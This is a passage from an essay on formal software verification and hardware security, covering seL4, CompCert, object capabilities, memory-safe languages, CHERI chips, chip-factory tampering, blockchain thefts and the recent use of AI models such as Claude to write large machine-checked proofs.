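Most defences get weaker as attackers improve, but a proof stays just as strong within the part of the software it covers. If a proof shows that no input can make a program write outside its own memory, an AI that tries a trillion inputs will fail just as an unskilled attacker would. This is the main attraction of proofs now that AI models can take over well-protected test networks, and an advantage over fixing flaws after someone finds them.

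A clever attacker will look for something the proof leaves out, however, and flaws in or around proved systems have usually been there.

| What people had proved | What went wrong | Where the gap was |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler | Testers found bugs in 2011 | A part without a proof, and the hardware model |
| Three systems that coordinate several computers | Researchers found 16 bugs in 2017, some of which crashed servers | Surrounding code, specifications and tools |
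| The way devices join a protected Wi-Fi network | A 2017 attack made devices reuse a secret key | The proof did not cover when a device installs its key |
| seL4 on some Intel processors | A 2018 hardware flaw let programs read the kernel's memory | The processor did not behave as the model assumed |

The compiler CompCert is an encouraging example. Testers used a program that generates random code to check whether compilers translate it correctly, and found 325 bugs in various compilers. Fisher and colleagues quote the testers' report that in about six years of processor time they found no wrong translations in the section of CompCert that had been proved correct, its middle section, whereas every other compiler they tested had such bugs. CompCert's developers later fixed the part where most of its bugs had been and proved it correct.

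The Intel case is more worrying because a false assumption about a processor can leave the same flaw in every machine that uses that processor. The seL4 developers had to change the kernel for those Intel processors.

Proved software also carries out harmful commands if they come with valid credentials. Even if Drexler's limited assemblers ran proved software, they would still make a weapon for anyone who had stolen the signing key. Proved software at a waterworks would likewise carry out harmful commands from a manager who had taken a bribe.

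So skill still helps an attacker, but there are fewer places to look for flaws. Defenders can check 1,500 lines of unproved code and a short list of assumptions much more easily than the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel.

### Permission lists and object capabilities

A perfect kernel is of limited use if it gives every program too much access. Most operating systems keep a list of which accounts may use each file, and a program gets all the permissions of the person who starts it. A card game, for example, can usually delete any photographs that its player is allowed to delete.

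An object capability is an unforgeable token that grants access to one thing and can be passed on. A program that uses capabilities can reach only the things it holds tokens for, so it is natural to give each program only the access its current task needs, a principle called least authority. seL4 uses capabilities to control access.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how permission lists can go wrong even with honest software. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder, which held its statistics and the customers' billing records. When a user asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the bills. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user didn't. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and the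 user had no token for the bills.

Capabilities have drawbacks too. A criminal can trick somebody into handing over a token, just as with a password. Tokens that people can pass on may also be hard to trace, whereas a list shows who has access and makes it easy to ban an abusive account. A system that uses tokens to prevent harm can also keep records of who used them.

### How the cuts multiply

Suppose a computer has ten programs and ten resources, such as the address book, the payment system and the camera. If every program can reach every resource, there are 100 possible accesses. If each program gets tokens for only the two resources it needs, 20 remain.

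Access can be limited the same way inside each program. Suppose every program has ten parts and every resource contains ten items, which makes 10,000 possible ways for a part to access an item. A program limited to two resources can reach 20 items. If each of its parts needs only four of them, the total falls to 400, or 4% of the original.

| Limits in force | Possible accesses | Share of original |
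|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% |
| Each program gets two resources | 2,000 | 20% |
| Each part also gets only four items | 400 | 4% |
| The same, but two old programs can't be divided | 720 | 7% |
| The same, but the two old programs also need every resource | 2,320 | 23% |

Older software is an exception because its programmers assumed they could trust every part of a program. The parts share memory, so an intruder who takes over one can usually control the rest. Engineers can put the whole program in a compartment but can't easily separate its parts. In the last row, two old programs out of ten account for 86% of the remaining exposure.

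Counting accesses weights them all equally, though some are more dangerous than others. If one of the remaining 400 lets a program open a dam's gates, it should concern the owners more than the 9,600 they have removed.

### Safer languages

Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using a block after releasing it. In C and C++, programmers must avoid these errors themselves. Memory-safe languages, including Java and Rust, prevent most of them automatically. This protection is much weaker than a full proof of correctness, but ordinary programmers can use it every day.

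Google's experience with its Android phone software is probably the best evidence that safer languages work. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Google mostly wrote new code in safer languages and left the old code alone, because programmers tend to find the flaws in old code over the years. AI may make that approach less safe, since it can find old flaws that people have missed for decades.

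Rust lets programmers switch off some checks, and in 2025 Google found a memory error in Android's Rust code shortly before releasing it. Google estimated that its Rust code had roughly one such flaw per five million lines, about a thousandth of the rate in its C and C++ code. Memory safety also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed servers all over the world, was in a program written in Java, a memory-safe language.

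### Safer chips

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International, builds similar protection into the processor. In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a number giving a location in memory, and a flawed program can change it to point anywhere. A CHERI pointer is in effect a capability, because it also carries limits on which memory the program may use it to reach and what it may do there, and the processor blocks any attempt to exceed them.

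CHERI may be the most practical way to protect software that nobody will pay to rewrite, because old C programs can run on it after fairly small changes. In a 2021 study, researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing some 1,600 of them, or roughly 0.026%. Microsoft estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory flaws reported to it in 2019.

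The main drawback is that people have to buy new chips. Arm, the British chip designer, produced a prototype in 2022, but ordinary phones and laptops don't have the full design. CHERI pointers also take up twice as much memory as ordinary ones. When the processor blocks an illegal access, the program usually crashes, so an attempted break-in can still cause an outage, which a hospital would prefer to an intrusion but would also need to plan for.

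### Tampering at the chip factory

All of this assumes that the chip is what its designers intended. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed how someone at a chip factory could add a tiny circuit to a finished design. The circuit stored a little electrical charge each time a program carried out a certain unusual operation. After enough repetitions in quick succession, it switched on and gave the program full control. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger it. The researchers built a working chip to show that the method was practical.

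No proof about software would reveal such a circuit, and neither would a proof about the chip's design, because a saboteur adds the circuit after the design is finished. The buyer could use design diversity here too, by running the same calculation on chips from several factories and comparing the answers. The buyer could also use a programmable chip, whose owner decides after manufacture which parts will do what. If the owner arranges them at random, a saboteur at the factory can't know where to put the circuit. Both methods cost more and usually run slower, so they are better suited to devices that guard signing keys than to office computers.

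Tampering with chips at a factory requires physical access and months of waiting, and the saboteur can't fix a mistake once the chips have shipped. Most intruders have easier options, but the effort might be worthwhile for a state that wants access to a rival's military computers.

### Why so few people used it

Peterson and colleagues blame the market first. A small company that intruders ignore can spend its money on features instead of security. If it succeeds, it becomes a target, but by then it has a large product built on weak foundations and enough money to manage the consequences. They compare this to escaping from a bear, which only requires running faster than somebody else.

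Buyers also notice speed more than security. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for an unproved rival, and that code from CompCert ran 12% slower than code from a popular compiler at a common setting. A company with 100,000 fully occupied servers would need about 12,000 more to make up for a 12% slowdown. It can calculate the cost of those servers, but not the savings from break-ins that never happen. Proved code can be fast, but programmers usually gain speed by adding shortcuts, and each shortcut needs its own proof.

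Experts in formal methods were also scarce. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000. Software companies rarely had to pay for the damage their flaws caused, so they had little reason to hire these experts.

Regulators were also part of a deadlock, according to a panel at the 2026 seL4 summit. Companies won't invest without a market, the market won't grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it is mature. European Union rules may ease this deadlock a little. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027, and a draft standard for operating systems under the act now includes formal verification. Without that change, makers of a proved system would have had to produce extra, weaker evidence to comply, such as scans of the code for memory errors that the proof had already ruled out.

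The biggest obstacle is the software already in use. Peterson and colleagues valued the computer industry at several trillion dollars, and nearly all of it depends on systems that are hard to secure.

### Replacing old systems from within

Peterson and colleagues therefore hoped for what they called a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. The new system grows up alongside the old one and works with it until enough people have switched that the old one can be retired. Personal computers displaced most mainframes this way. Cities prepare for earthquakes in a similar way, by requiring owners to strengthen buildings when they renovate instead of tearing everything down at once.

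Engineers can run an old system in a compartment on top of seL4 and move its functions out one at a time. A project for American satellites, described in the summit abstracts, starts with all the old flight software in one compartment. Developers then move each program that needs protection to the new system, and the satellite software keeps working throughout. ABB, which makes protection equipment for electricity grids and transport, has tested seL4 as a way to keep time-critical safety functions separate from less important software on the same hardware. This separation would make it easier to update the less important software without recertifying everything.

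The compartment protects everything outside it but not the old program inside it. That was enough for the quadcopter, which could fly without its camera. It would help little at a waterworks if the program in the compartment controlled the pumps.

Some proved software is already in wide use. Firefox and Chrome contain proved cryptographic code, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has put seL4 in some of its cars. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and built systems on it. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have adopted tools from HACMS. The US Air Force planned to test software built with formal methods on Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. The magazine also reports the argument that a little more work at the start nearly eliminates debugging later.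 That may be true of new military software, but it doesn't help owners of old programs.

### Blockchains as a proving ground

Supporters of secure foundations often point to blockchains as a market that does punish weak security. Anyone who finds a serious flaw can steal money immediately, and the owners usually can't get it back. Insecure projects should therefore fail early, and those that survive should be secure.

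Bitcoin's core software offers some support for this. In 2010 a flaw let someone create 184 billion bitcoins, though the total was meant never to exceed 21 million. Developers released a fix within hours, and users dropped the false coins from the record. Bitcoin has since grown enormously, and no one is known to have stolen money by breaking its basic rules.

The software and people around blockchains have fared much worse. In 2022 thieves took more than $500 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. Moving money required five of nine keys, but one company controlled four and could still use a fifth because nobody had cancelled a temporary permission from the year before. In 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by altering the web page on which its staff approved transfers. The staff approved the theft because the page showed a routine transfer. A proof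 of the blockchain's rules would not have prevented either theft, since valid keys approved both transfers.

The Ronin theft is also a warning for the nine-country active shield described earlier, in which control of any five parts was enough. The nine parts give much less protection than nine separate defences would if one owner holds several of the keys.

Blockchains have shown that attackers who stand to gain a lot of money can quickly expose weak designs. But people can learn from such attacks only if society survives the failures, as it can with a hundred bankrupt exchanges. It might not survive the failure of even one safeguard on a self-copying product.

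### AI starts writing the proofs

For years the main objection to formal verification was how much work it took, and AI has started to reduce that work. An early account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In April 2026, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reported a 7,800-line proof about a compiler, completed with AI in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

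Researchers have also used seL4 to test how well AI can write proofs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result, on a different selection, was 27.06%. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining AI with conventional proof tools proved 77.6% of another set. People had already written the specification and broken the problem into theorems, and the models may have seen some of the published proofs in their early training, so these results don't show that AI could have done three-quarters of the original work.

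A much larger project followed in October 2026. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 375 times the length of the seL4 proof.

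The libraries already came with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

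In 2017 Fisher and colleagues advised against proving existing code, because it was much harder than writing the code and the proof together. The Anthropic result suggests that this advice is out of date for simple properties. Most of the proofs show only that a library won't misuse memory, not that it gives the right answers, though Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use. A copy compiled for another processor would need its own proof.

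Others are working on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does on the x86 processors most PCs and servers use. In November, TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026) described AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system that proves that compiled code, including cryptographic code, behaves as intended.

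### Someone still has to write the specification

A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, accepts or rejects each step, so nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof or trust the AI that wrote them. People do need to read the specification, because a correct proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement.

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That gap is easy to see, but few people could spot a similar one in the specification of a power station's controls.

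Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives an example from cryptography. A mistake in the part that people had to trust made one theorem weaker than intended, although Claude had proved the stronger version. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to check. The exercise took one to two times as long as writing the research paper it was checking, and it exposed a real bug.

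Even an incomplete proof can help find flaws. Engineers working on the Monad blockchain found that AI models often missed bugs when reviewing the code but noticed them when they had to prove it correct, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). An attacker could use the same method but would gain less, because a finished proof protects only the defender.

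### What it would cost to rewrite the rest

seL4 cost very roughly $400 a line. The table applies that price to larger amounts of software, and then a price ten times lower, to show what AI might save.

| Software | Lines of code | At $400 a line | At $40 a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | $16 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Core of a typical Linux system | 250 million | $100 billion | $10 billion |
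| All the world's software | 500 billion (a guess) | $200 trillion | $20 trillion |

The figures for larger systems are probably too low, because the difficulty of a proof tends to grow faster than the size of the program. Linux also changes every day, so somebody would have to keep repairing the proof. Even so, $16 billion for a proved kernel is less than twice the damage from NotPetya. Proving all software would be unaffordable at either price, and AI is adding new code all the time.

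Translating old code into a safer language takes less work than proving it correct. Older tools could translate C into Rust automatically, but the result kept most of the original's unsafe patterns, with Rust's checks switched off. In 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, said his goal was to remove all the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a million lines per engineer per month. He later said that this was a research project and that Microsoft wasn't rewriting Windows with AI. By comparison, the seL4 team produced about 40 proved lines per person per month, counting the time spent on tools.

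A translation can introduce new mistakes, and other programs may depend on odd behaviour in the old version. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, or try to prove them equivalent. For a factory controller, they would also have to test the new version on the actual equipment, and AI doesn't make that testing much faster.

Small programs that guard something dangerous are therefore sensible ones to prove first. The part of a benchtop DNA synthesiser that checks for approval could be a few thousand lines long. Its specification, that the machine must make nothing without a valid approval for that exact sequence, could fit on a page. At seL4's price, proving 5,000 lines would cost about $2 million, and every machine of that model could run the proved code. An intruder would then have to steal the approval key, corrupt the list of dangerous sequences or tamper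 with the machine itself.
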